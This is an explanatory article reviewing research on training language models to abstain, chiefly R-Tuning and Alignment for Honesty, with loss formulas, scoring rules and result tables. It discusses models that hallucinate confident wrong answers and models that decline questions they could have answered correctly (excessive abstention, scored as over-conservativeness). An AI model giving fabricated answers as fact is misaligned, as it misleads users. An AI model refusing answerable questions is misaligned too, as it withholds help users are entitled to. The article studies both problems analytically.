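# Training language models to say "I don't know": how researchers in China estimate what a model knows, and what abstention costs

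## What it means to train a model to say "I don't know"

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence. It nearly always answers a factual question, whether or not its training supplied the fact. When it lacks the knowledge and gives a fluent wrong answer, the result is called a hallucination. When it instead says "I don't know" or something similar, it is abstaining. Much of the research literature calls this refusal, a word it also uses for turning down harmful requests. Training a model to abstain is difficult because nobody has a list of what it knows. Researchers have to estimate its knowledge boundary, the line between the questions it can answer and those it cannot. If they misplace this line, the model either keeps hallucinating or starts to decline questions it would have answered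 correctly, which is called excessive abstention.

Two papers from late 2023 began this line of work. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the University of Illinois, trained models to answer and then state whether they were sure. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and Carnegie Mellon, trained models to refuse when their answer would probably be wrong. Its definition of honesty comes from the Analects of Confucius, in which wisdom is saying "I know" when you know and "I don't know" when you don't. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), from a second team at Fudan and Shanghai AI Laboratory, followed soon after. Xipeng Qiu of Fudan co-wrote both Shanghai papers.

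### Why ordinary fine-tuning rewards a guess

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, "Where is Benedict located?" The replies included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the expected answer, Hubbard County.

Now suppose that this question and its correct answer turn up in the data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a model further to reproduce example answers. The training minimises a loss, which for an answer of T tokens is

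$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

The loss falls only as the model gives "Hubbard County" more probability. Giving probability to "I don't know" helps no more than giving it to "Texas". The model can lower the loss by memorising this one pair, which helps with one question. It can also lower the loss by becoming more likely to name a specific place whenever a question asks for one, without knowing the answer, and this habit carries over to questions outside the training set.

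John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, on April 19, 2023 (date and place from Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). The Decoder reported the example he used. If a model already knows that Star Wars is science fiction, fine-tuning on that answer teaches it to give correct answers. If it has never seen the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, fine-tuning on the answer "Solo" teaches it to answer without knowing. Both training answers are true, but their effect depends on whether the model already knew the fact.

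*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) stated this idea before the talk did, and applied it to any system that imitates a better-informed demonstrator. If h is what the demonstrator knows and the model does not, the closest the model can come to imitating the demonstrator is an average over everything h might be, $P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)P(h)$. When the model draws a reply from that average, it in effect guesses h and then writes as confidently as if the guess were an observed fact.

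Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explained Schulman's case in detail and concluded that trainers must use reinforcement learning for questions that rest on the model's own knowledge, because they cannot see what the model knows and so cannot keep unknown answers out of supervised data. Zhang and colleagues start from the same diagnosis, and Yang and colleagues credit it to Schulman and to *R-Tuning*. Both teams in effect reject Goldberg's conclusion by trying to find out what the model knows before they train it.

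Some of Goldberg's readers were not persuaded. One cited a chart in the paper on InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, which Schulman co-authored. The chart showed supervised models hallucinating less than those also trained with reinforcement learning. Another reader answered that the chart pooled several model sizes and that the advantage held only for the largest. A third asked why training, if it updates all of a network's weights, would not add the missing fact, a question that took experiments to settle.

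### What the experiments found

Gekhman and colleagues ran the most controlled experiment. They used EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns facts from Wikidata into short questions, and sorted the questions by what PaLM 2-S could already answer. They used ten prompts for each question, each with a different set of four worked examples. From each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They counted a question as unknown if none of the 170 was right, and 36% of the questions were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown questions.

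The model did learn the unknown facts, but slowly. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, accuracy fell. In a linear fit that explained 86% of the variance, test accuracy was 36.9 points, plus 7.3 times the fraction of the dataset made up of known examples the model had learned, minus 8.3 times the corresponding fraction for unknown examples. The harm was smaller on kinds of fact absent from the training data, with a coefficient of −3.0. For example, training on "where" questions the model couldn't answer made it worse at "who founded" questions. On test questions that the base model had always answered correctly, a model trained only on unknown examples scored 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

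This is good evidence for Schulman's hypothesis, but most of the damage came with long training, and stopping early or filtering out the unknown examples avoided most of it. The study covers only one model and short answers, and it uses test accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also criticizes earlier tests for mixing different types of knowledge in training, which makes it hard to tell which type does the harm.

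Yang and colleagues found the same effect by accident. They started with 1,000 questions that Llama-2-Chat 13B, a 2023 model from Meta, had all answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way on 8,000 other questions paired with correct answers, about a quarter of which it could hardly have known. Its accuracy on the original 1,000 dropped to 87.7%, while versions trained to abstain on the unknown questions scored about 96%. The researchers offer the guessing hypothesis only as an assumption about the cause, which seems right because the comparison did not isolate it.

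In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that when a question is unfamiliar, a model falls back on a "blind guess", the single distribution of answers that minimises the loss over all the unfamiliar training examples taken together. They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D; in another, half were B and half were C. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread and the second's towards B and C.

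In their test with open questions, they trained one model to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions, and another on the same number of "I don't know" answers scattered at random. The first abstained more as the test questions became less familiar, while the second's abstention rate was unrelated to familiarity. So a model learns to abstain selectively only if the "I don't know" answers in its training data are paired with questions it cannot answer.

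Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors already arise in pretraining, the first stage of training on raw text, before any fine-tuning. They arise wherever the model cannot tell false statements from facts. If so, a model would still make mistakes after bad fine-tuning examples were removed, and would still need a way to decline to answer.

### The shared recipe

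The training methods differ in detail but follow one outline. Researchers put each training question to the model, usually several times, and compare the replies with the reference answer. The share of correct replies is the expected accuracy, so 3 right out of 10 gives 0.3. If the expected accuracy reaches a chosen cutoff, called the known threshold, they label the question known. They pair each known question with a correct answer, often one that the model itself wrote, and each unknown question with a fixed refusal such as "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". They then train the model on these pairs and test it on new questions. *R-Tuning* departs slightly from this outline. It asks each question only once in its basic form, and it keeps the answer and appends a statement of certainty.

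Labels that mark questions as known or unknown apply only to the model that was tested. Goldberg pointed out that a model trained to copy another model's outputs may learn to make up answers when only the other model knew the fact, and to abstain when only the other model lacked it. The labels also depend on the accuracy threshold researchers choose for counting a question as known. With ten samples per question, Yang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 in their main experiment and Cheng and colleagues set it at 1.0, so a question with an expected accuracy of 0.3 counts as known under the first threshold and unknown under the second.

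A few datasets recur. Both Shanghai teams built their training sets from TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions with short answers. A program can mark a reply by checking whether it contains the reference answer. Cheng and colleagues cite an evaluation in which this method agreed with human judges about 90% of the time. Natural Questions consists of real search queries. Yang and colleagues tested on a subset with unambiguous answers to see whether abstention carried over to a different kind of question. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam over many subjects, with four options per question, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

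Researchers test these models by counting right answers, wrong answers and questions declined. Gekhman and colleagues tried the method as a side experiment, on a training set where the model didn't know the answers to half the questions. When they kept the correct answers in the training set and stopped training early, the model answered every test question and got 43 in 100 right and 57 wrong. When they replaced the answers in the unknown half with "I don't know", it answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, that is about 36 right, 22 wrong and 41 declined. Precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, rose by almost 19 points, but the model got about 7 fewer questions right in every 100, a loss that isn't visible in reports that give only precision.

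Supervised fine-tuning only trains the model to copy the target replies. Preference learning uses pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a separate scoring model. Cheng and colleagues ranked a correct answer above "I don't know" for questions the model knew and reversed the order for ones it didn't, so the pairs explicitly penalise needless abstention.

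In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common algorithm for this. The score may come from a fixed rule or from a reward model, a second network trained to rate replies. Goldberg noted that a model that never produces "I don't know" is never rewarded for it, so some supervised training has to come first. He also worried that either kind of training would make the model produce the phrase too often.

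### Knowing, and being aware of it

Cheng and colleagues sort the outcomes into four "knowledge quadrants". The first word of each quadrant's name describes the model's awareness, and the second describes whether it actually has the knowledge.

| Quadrant | Has the answer? | Aware of that? | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | yes | yes | correct answer |
| Unknown known | yes | no | declines (excessive abstention) |
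| Known unknown | no | yes | declines |
| Unknown unknown | no | no | wrong answer |

Training aims to move questions out of the two "unaware" rows. The scheme is useful for counting, but it infers awareness from behaviour, and a model might decline for other reasons. Goldberg gives the example of a model that has learned to decline a whole type of question, such as anything about people. Some of the questions it declined would count as known unknowns, even though it had not distinguished what it knew from what it didn't.

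### When answering pays

How often a model ought to abstain depends on what a wrong answer costs. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose L. If the chance of being right is p, then answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That exceeds zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With L = 1, the model should answer when its probability of being right is above 0.5. With L = 3, that probability should be above 0.75. With L = 0, the model should always answer, because a wrong answer carries no penalty.

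A benchmark that counts only correct answers sets L at 0. Kalai and colleagues mainly object to this scoring, which they argue causes hallucination to persist, and they want the main benchmarks to change it. For example, of Gekhman's two models, the one that never abstains gets more answers right per 100 questions, 43 to 36. With L = 1, it scores −14 and the abstaining model scores about +14.

Kang and colleagues used the same arithmetic in reinforcement learning. They gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, which corresponds to L = 1.5 and a cut-off of 0.6 if abstention scores 0. When abstention did score 0, the models abstained more often as questions became less familiar. When it scored −3, the same as a wrong answer, guessing could never score lower than abstaining, and the models guessed.

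The rule also shows which users each threshold for counting a question as known would suit. If expected accuracy is a fair estimate of p, a threshold of 0.1 suits a user for whom a wrong answer does a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good. A threshold of 1.0, taken literally, would suit a user only if a wrong answer did infinite harm.

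## R-Tuning: answering, then stating whether one is sure

To apply the break-even rule, a user needs an estimate of p, the chance that a given answer is right. R-Tuning provides a rough one by having the model state after each answer whether it is sure, and the user decides what to do with the unsure answers. Zhang and colleagues published the final version of the paper at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in June 2024. They tested R-Tuning on three models that are now old: OpenLLaMA-3B (an open reproduction of Meta's first LLaMA) and Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B.

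### Making the training data

The researchers start with a pretrained model and a dataset of questions with reference answers. They ask the model each question once, at temperature 0, so it always picks the most probable next token. They put the question in the certain set if the first few tokens of the reply contain the reference answer, and in the uncertain set otherwise. For multiple-choice questions, they take the option letter with the highest probability as the reply.

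Every training example then consists of a question, its reference answer, and a follow-up question: "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The researchers append "I am sure" to examples in the certain set and "I am unsure" to those in the uncertain set. For example, one question in the paper asks where Blaine Willenborg was born. If a model got it wrong in the sorting step, the training example would still give the correct answer, Miami, followed by "I am unsure".

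Supervised fine-tuning makes one pass through these examples. The loss is the usual one, computed on the answer and the statement of certainty. With q for the question, a for the reference answer and c for the statement of certainty, and ignoring the division by length, the loss on one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(c \mid q, a).$$

At test time, the model writes its own answer. A program then adds the follow-up question and the words "I am", and the model completes the sentence. The overall score is a weighted average of the model's confidence in the answer and its confidence in the statement of certainty.

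In both training sets, the statement of certainty always follows a correct answer, even when the statement is "I am unsure". The model therefore gets no practice in spotting its own mistakes, but it can learn which kinds of question the untuned model tended to get wrong.

A variant, R-Tuning-U, sorts the questions without looking at the reference answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled k = 10 answers to each question at temperature 0.7 and computed the entropy

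$$u = -\sum_{j} p(a_j \mid q)\,\ln p(a_j \mid q),$$

where p(aⱼ | q) is the share of the ten samples that gave answer aⱼ. Ten identical answers give u = 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy went into the uncertain set. The training examples still contained the reference answers, but Zhang and colleagues note that combining this sorting with refusals in place of answers would reduce the need for labelled data, and leave that for future work.

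Entropy measures whether the model's answers agree, so a question goes into the certain set if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times. Splitting the questions in half is also arbitrary. If a model knew the answers to nine questions in ten, the rule would still label half of all questions uncertain.

To see how the certain and uncertain sets differed, the researchers also put the training questions to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, five times each. On ParaRel, a dataset of short factual questions, the average entropy of GPT-3.5's answers was 0.475 for questions LLaMA-7B had got right and 0.694 for questions it had got wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the uncertain set holds many questions that are hard for other models too. A model trained on these labels may therefore learn to say "unsure" whenever a question looks hard, which would often be correct even if the model never checked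 its own knowledge.

### Keeping the answer or replacing it

The main version of R-Tuning keeps the reference answer for every question, known or not, a design that Zhang and colleagues call padding. The example command in their released code also builds the data with a setting named "unsure". The main version therefore does not train the model to say "I don't know" in place of an answer, although the paper's title, which ends with *Instructing Large Language Models to Say 'I Don't Know'*, suggests that it does. A separate variant, R-Tuning-R, described in appendix A.3, replaces the answers to uncertain questions with an expression of uncertainty.

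Later papers often describe the variant as if it were R-Tuning itself. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, a reinforcement-learning paper from the University of Virginia and Meta, describe R-Tuning as training with "I don't know" as the correct label. For their R-Tuning baseline, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" if none was right. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) also uses the name R-tuning for a procedure with refusals as training targets. The name may have added to the confusion. It is short for "refusal-aware instruction tuning", which now also refers to a family of methods, and *GRAIT* (2025) defines that family by the replacement of answers with refusals. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, correctly describe R-Tuning as appending uncertainty markers.

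Results published under the name "R-Tuning" therefore need careful reading. In closed-book tests by Wei and colleagues, where the model had only its own knowledge, their baseline cut Llama-3.1-8B's average rate of wrong answers from 53.1% to 33.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 32.1% to 19.9%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, correct answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8%. These drops occurred even though a question counted as unknown only if none of 256 answers was right. Gui and colleagues report a much better result for Llama-3.1-8B, with correct responses steady at 62.3% and wrong answers down from 30.4% to 12.0%. However, their questions come with documents that usually contain the answer, and they count a refusal as correct when a needed document is missing. When Wei and colleagues supplied documents, their own baseline no longer reduced Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers (37.7% before,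 40.1% after). The difference between the two papers' results is probably due more to the documents than to how each team built its labels.

### Guessing with a warning attached

Zhang and colleagues, like Schulman, blame hallucination on training models to answer questions they don't know the answer to, yet their main method still does this. The first term of the loss, −log P(a | q), is the same as in ordinary tuning and also applies to uncertain questions. If the model doesn't know where Willenborg was born, training still pushes it towards naming a city. The second term, which is new, teaches the model to add a warning.

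The results suggest that models still guess after R-Tuning, which is meant to make those guesses recognisable. On ParaRel questions like those in training, LLaMA-7B trained with R-Tuning-U answered 65.3% correctly, close to the 62.7% for an ordinarily tuned model that took the majority answer from ten samples. About a third of the R-Tuning-U model's answers were still wrong, counting those it was unsure of.

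Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for accepting this. Replacing the answers discards correct ones that the model could learn from, and it makes the model give either an answer or an expression of uncertainty instead of both. When the model gives both, a user can decide after training how much risk to accept. Training on unknown answers may also do little harm because the model sees each example only once. In the PaLM experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, most of the damage came after many passes through the data. Longer training would make R-Tuning harder to defend, because the model would memorise more of the unknown answers while the "unsure" labels still described the untuned model.

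The method also depends on someone acting on the warning. A user who reads "New York. I am unsure" has still received a wrong answer, but has more reason to check it. If a program hides every unsure answer, R-Tuning works as an abstention method, but the program also hides any unsure answers that were right.

### What replacement did

For R-Tuning-R, Zhang and colleagues drew on 16 expressions of uncertainty that Yin and colleagues published in 2023, including "The answer is unknown", "It is impossible to know" and "There is much debate". These suit questions that nobody can answer, but they are false for a question about a birthplace, because the answer is on record and only the model lacks it. One of the trained models replied "It is not known" to the question about Willenborg.

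The appendix gives the share of questions that each R-Tuning-R model answered and its accuracy on those. Multiplying the two gives the number of right answers per 100 questions. The table compares these figures with the results of ordinary tuning, for test questions from the same domains as the training data.

| Test set and model | Right before tuning | Ordinary tuning: right / wrong | R-Tuning-R: right / wrong / declined |
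|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 36 | 61 / 39 | 37 / 8 / 55 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 38 | 64 / 36 | 38 / 6 / 56 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 42 | 67 / 33 | 38 / 6 / 56 |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 21 | 21 / 79 | 1 / 5 / 94 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 27 | 33 / 67 | 4 / 5 / 90 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 41 | 43 / 57 | 24 / 18 / 57 |

This result looks better against the untuned model than against ordinary tuning. On ParaRel, R-Tuning-R kept nearly all of the untuned model's right answers and removed most of the wrong ones, but it gave 24 to 28 fewer right answers per 100 than ordinary tuning. If each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, LLaMA-13B scores about 33 per 100 on ParaRel with either method.

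The large gain from ordinary tuning also casts doubt on the labels. Ordinary tuning raised OpenLLaMA-3B from 36 to 61 right answers on new questions from the same 15 domains as the training questions. Some of that gain may come from lucky guesses. But tuning also teaches a model the expected form of an answer, and a reply in the wrong form would have failed the sorting test. Sorting questions by one reply from an untuned model therefore probably labels as unknown many that the model could answer after a little training.

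Some of the lost answers were to questions the original model had answered correctly. Before tuning, OpenLLaMA-3B correctly answered 36 of every 100 questions in the ParaRel test set. It was right on 71.5% of the questions that its R-Tuning-R version later answered, which accounts for 32 of those 36. The tuned version therefore declined about 4 questions in every 100 that the original had answered correctly. For LLaMA-13B, the figure is 7 in every 100.

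The single test has a different weakness on MMLU, where blind guessing alone would put about a quarter of the questions in the certain set. OpenLLaMA-3B did no better than chance and its "certain" labels were close to random, so declining 94% of the questions was sensible. LLaMA-7B did better than chance after ordinary tuning, so its 90% refusal rate looks excessive.

### Average precision and the in-domain results

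For the main version, which always answers, Zhang and colleagues use average precision. They rank a model's answers from the most to the least confident, and go down the list one answer at a time. P(k) is the share of right answers among the top k. R(k), the recall, is the number of right answers in the top k divided by the number of right answers in the whole list. In its usual form, the score is

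$$\text{AP} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl(R(k) - R(k-1)\bigr)\,P(k).$$

Recall rises only at each right answer on the list, so the score is the average of the precision at those points. Suppose a model answers four questions and gets three right. If the wrong answer comes last, the precision at each right answer is 1, so the score is 1. If the wrong answer comes first, the precisions are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the score is 0.64. On a long list, a random ranking scores about the same as the model's accuracy.

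These are the in-domain scores, in percent:

| Model | ParaRel: R-Tuning | ParaRel: ordinary | MMLU: R-Tuning | MMLU: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 93.23 | 92.89 | 24.96 | 24.19 |
| LLaMA-7B | 93.64 | 93.32 | 59.05 | 58.16 |
| LLaMA-13B | 94.44 | 94.00 | 68.87 | 51.93 |

R-Tuning scores higher in every row, but by less than half a point on ParaRel, where ordinary tuning already ranked its answers well. On MMLU, the two OpenLLaMA-3B scores are what a random ranking of random guesses would give. R-Tuning-U did slightly better than the main version on ParaRel, scoring 93.33, 94.39 and 95.39.

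The 17-point gain for LLaMA-13B on MMLU is the only large one, and Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that R-Tuning scales well with model size. It looks more like the result of an unusually poor run of ordinary tuning, whose 13B model scored below its 7B model although it answered more questions correctly. When the researchers trained on a mixture of five datasets, LLaMA-13B scored 74.95 on MMLU with ordinary tuning and 73.81 with R-Tuning. R-Tuning had the higher average in that experiment at all three model sizes, but ordinary tuning scored higher in 6 of the 15 in-domain comparisons. Its lead was 10 points for LLaMA-7B on WiCE, a test of whether a passage supports a claim.

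The ordinary model's ranking uses only its confidence in the answer, while R-Tuning's also uses its confidence in the statement of certainty. A better score for R-Tuning could therefore come from better training or just from the second signal. Zhang and colleagues report that R-Tuning also beats sampling ten answers at test time. This result surprised them, and they offer only a hypothesis to explain it.

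Neither of the paper's measures penalizes a model for losing right answers. The paper uses "accuracy" to mean precision, so a model that answers one question correctly and declines the rest scores 100%. Average precision divides by the number of right answers the model gave. If training cut these from 60 to 10 in every 100, the score could still be perfect, as long as those 10 were ranked first.

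Average precision also depends only on the order of the answers, whereas the break-even rule needs an actual probability. For R-Tuning-U, the researchers measured expected calibration error, an average of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. It was between 0.018 and 0.064 on in-domain ParaRel and between 0.092 and 0.212 on MMLU. A user could therefore apply the rule to the model's confidence with little error on ParaRel, but on MMLU, if the model stated a confidence of 0.75, the actual chance that the answer was correct could easily be on the other side of a cut-off.

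Zhang and colleagues also tested min-loss training. They first trained a model to replace unknown answers with an expression of uncertainty, then continued training on the smaller of two losses, one for the reference answer and one for the expression of uncertainty. On in-domain ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B was more precise with this method than with R-Tuning-R (91.8% against 82.8%) but answered fewer questions (26.5% against 44.7%). They conclude that no fine-tuning method can achieve both high accuracy and a high answer rate, because a model's knowledge is limited.

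Precision times answer rate equals the share of all questions answered correctly, which cannot exceed the share the model is able to get right. R-Tuning-R had not reached that limit. On the same questions, LLaMA-13B answered more with min-loss training than with R-Tuning-R (48.3% against 44.0%) and was slightly more precise (88.0% against 87.1%).

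## Alignment for Honesty: replacing wrong answers with a refusal

Zhang and colleagues tried replacing answers with refusals only as a variant, and they marked a question as uncertain after one failed attempt. Yang and colleagues made replacement their main method and asked the model each question ten times. They worked at the Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR), Pengfei Liu's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and presented "Alignment for Honesty" at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They argue that an honest model answers what it knows and declines the rest, and that a model can learn this from examples.

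### From knowledge to questions

Yang and colleagues find a model's knowledge boundary by classifying questions according to whether the model can answer them correctly. The model should decline the questions it cannot answer correctly, even if its weights contain the relevant fact. The researchers give two reasons why listing the facts a model has learned would be impractical. Most developers do not disclose their training data, and a model that fits its training data perfectly may still fail to use a fact from it. For example, a model may be able to name a celebrity's mother but fail to name the celebrity when asked for the mother's child.

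They express this as a value function. Let x be a question and y the model's reply. The function c(x, y) is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a refusal. The function k(x) is 1 if the model knows the answer and −1 if it does not. The researchers multiply these two numbers, and give the reply a value of 1 when the product is 1 and a value of 0 when it is anything else.

The product is 1 only when the model answers a known question correctly or refuses an unknown one. A needless refusal therefore has the same value as a hallucination, as does a lucky right answer to an unknown question. The formula does not include a method for working out k(x), so the researchers have to estimate it from the model's sampled answers.

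### Three ways to label one question

In the paper's example, the model is asked to name the dwarf who is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings*. It answers ten times at temperature 1, so its replies vary. Three replies correctly name Gimli, and the other seven are wrong, including one that names Thorin Oakenshield, a dwarf from *The Hobbit*. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.3.

The **Absolute** scheme applies the known threshold of 0.1 directly. One right answer in ten is enough, so the dwarf question counts as known. The training target is one of the model's own right answers, chosen at random. If all ten replies had been wrong, the target would have been a fixed apology saying the model cannot provide an answer.

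The **Confidence** method uses the same rule for k(x), but each known answer starts with a statement of confidence. In the numerical version, for example, the model learns to say that it is only about 30% confident and then to name Gimli. The verbal version has five grades, including "I'm not completely sure about this, but" and, at the top, "I'm absolutely certain that". R-Tuning instead puts the statement of certainty after the answer. In both methods, the training answer is correct even when the stated confidence is low. Yang and colleagues left calibration outside the scope of their work, and their scoring ignores the stated confidence.

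**Multisample** keeps all ten samples and replaces each wrong one with the apology. The dwarf question appears ten times in the training data, three times with Gimli as the answer and seven times with a refusal. A model that learned these proportions exactly would decline 70% of the time when sampled. But at test time the researchers always take the most probable next token, so such a model would decline every time. Multisample should therefore behave roughly as if it had a threshold of one half for counting a question as known, although it does not set one. The effective threshold may be somewhat higher, because the apology always has the same wording while the right answers vary and split their probability.

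### The training set

The researchers drew 8,000 TriviaQA questions from a pool balanced so that the model got half right and half wrong in a single reply at temperature 0. The quarter of the 8,000 that the model could hardly have known seem to be the questions with no right answer in ten samples. If so, about half of the questions the model failed at temperature 0 had at least one right answer in the ten samples. A single test like R-Tuning's would have labelled all of these questions unknown.

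The prompts in both training and testing included permission to decline if the model did not know the answer. Training updated all of the model's weights, with two passes through the data for Absolute and Confidence and one for Multisample. But Multisample has ten times as many examples, so its model still received five times as many updates, which could account for some of its advantage.

### Scoring the change

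To measure the effect of training, Yang and colleagues compare each test reply with the original model's reply to the same question. There are nine possible combinations:

| After training | Right before | Wrong before | Declined before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Declined | 7 | 8 | 9 |

With N₇ for the number of questions in cell 7, and so on, the two basic scores are

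$$S_{\text{prudence}}=\frac{N_8+N_9}{N_5+N_6+N_8+N_9},\qquad S_{\text{over-cons.}}=\frac{N_7}{N_1+N_4+N_7}.$$

The prudence score covers questions that the original model did not answer correctly and the trained model still does not. It is the share of these that the trained model declines. The over-conservativeness score is the share of the original model's right answers that turned into refusals, so it measures excessive abstention. The honesty score averages prudence with the complement of over-conservativeness:

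$$S_{\text{honesty}}=\tfrac12\bigl(S_{\text{prudence}}+1-S_{\text{over-cons.}}\bigr).$$

A model that never abstains gets 0 on both basic scores, which gives it an honesty score of 50%. A model that always abstains gets 100% on both, and its honesty score is also 50%. Declining at random while otherwise answering as before gives the same result. If a model declines 30% of questions this way, both basic scores are about 30% and the honesty score stays at about 50%. An honesty score above 50% therefore means that the model declined more often on questions the original model got wrong than on those it got right.

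The honesty score also contains a hidden price for wrong answers. Suppose the original model was right on a share A of the questions, and training changes only which ones it declines. Declining a question that the model had a chance p of getting right adds (1 − p)/(1 − A) to prudence and p/A to over-conservativeness, on average and up to a common factor. The honesty score rises if the first is larger, which works out to

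$$p < A.$$

The score therefore rewards a model for declining every question on which its chance of being right is below its original average accuracy. Llama-2-Chat 13B got 73.71% of the TriviaQA test questions right, so its cut-off is about 0.74. By the break-even rule, that cut-off suits a user for whom a wrong answer does 2.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The training labels use a threshold of 0.1, which suits a user for whom a wrong answer does only a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good. So Absolute trains the model to answer many questions that the honesty score rewards it for declining. Because the cut-off depends on a model's original accuracy, honesty scores are also hard to compare between models.

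### Results on TriviaQA

These are the results for Llama-2-Chat 13B, in percent. The "unaligned" row is the original model with a plain question prompt, and the "prompting" row is the same model with the prompt that permits refusal. Ordinary tuning used the same 8,000 questions, with reference answers for the ones the model did not know.

| Method | Accuracy | Honesty | Prudence | Over-conservativeness |
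|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 73.71 | 50.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary tuning | 71.47 | 50.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompting | 64.70 | 60.64 | 33.77 | 12.50 |
| Absolute | 71.30 | 68.88 | 47.70 | 9.94 |
| Confidence, numerical | 69.80 | 74.37 | 61.11 | 12.38 |
| Confidence, verbal | 73.34 | 74.12 | 58.91 | 10.68 |
| Multisample | 68.88 | 75.91 | 67.72 | 15.89 |

Absolute beat prompting on every measure, so training did more than make the model refuse more often. Its labels may explain why its prudence was only 47.70%. If they counted as known about half of the questions that the original model failed at temperature 0, a model that followed the labels perfectly would decline only the other half. Absolute also made some mistakes of its own. It declined about 10% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, although most of those would have had at least one right answer in ten samples.

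The verbal Confidence scheme assigns refusals to the same training questions as Absolute, yet its prudence is 11 points higher and its accuracy 2 points higher. Yang and colleagues think the graded statements help the model locate its knowledge boundary more precisely. They suggest that accuracy may be higher because the model does extra computation while writing the prefix, or because the prefix has a protective effect when training covers facts the model knows only weakly, but they leave the question open. They report no error bars because repeated runs would have cost too much, so the quarter-point difference in honesty between the verbal and numerical versions means little.

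Multisample has the highest honesty score and is also the most conservative of the trained models. Its over-conservativeness score of 15.89% means that, out of every 100 questions, it declined about 12 that the original model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell by only 4.8 points, from 73.71% to 68.88%, so at least 7 of those 12 were offset. New correct answers must account for some of these, and the rest come from replies that apologise and then give the right answer, which count as refusals in the over-conservativeness score but as correct in the accuracy score. The researchers say such replies are rare, but the published scores do not separate the two effects.

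*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cites these results as evidence that updating all of a model's weights can damage its ability to answer questions. It instead uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. A separate layer outputs the model's confidence score. The precaution is sensible, but Yang and colleagues updated all the weights in every model they trained, so their experiment does not measure how much accuracy training fewer weights would have preserved.

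### Thresholds, other models and other tasks

In an appendix, the researchers raised the threshold for Absolute from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Prudence and over-conservativeness both rose with the threshold. The researchers recommend a higher threshold for users who care most about being able to trust the answers.

"Alignment for Honesty" also tests the verbal Confidence scheme on two other sizes of Llama-2-Chat and on three Chinese models: InternLM from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Qwen from Alibaba, and Baichuan2 from Baichuan. The table gives honesty and accuracy on TriviaQA, in percent.

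| Model | Accuracy before | Prompting: honesty / accuracy | Confidence, verbal: honesty / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 69.07 | 62.74 / 44.58 | 72.31 / 68.12 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 73.71 | 60.64 / 64.70 | 74.12 / 73.34 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 84.55 | 56.66 / 79.33 | 71.27 / 83.10 |
| InternLM-Chat-7B | 41.93 | 55.63 / 29.12 | 70.81 / 38.24 |
| Qwen-Chat-7B | 44.43 | 50.00 / 1.46 | 68.53 / 49.60 |
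| Baichuan2-Chat-7B | 58.86 | 55.21 / 57.57 | 74.37 / 51.24 |

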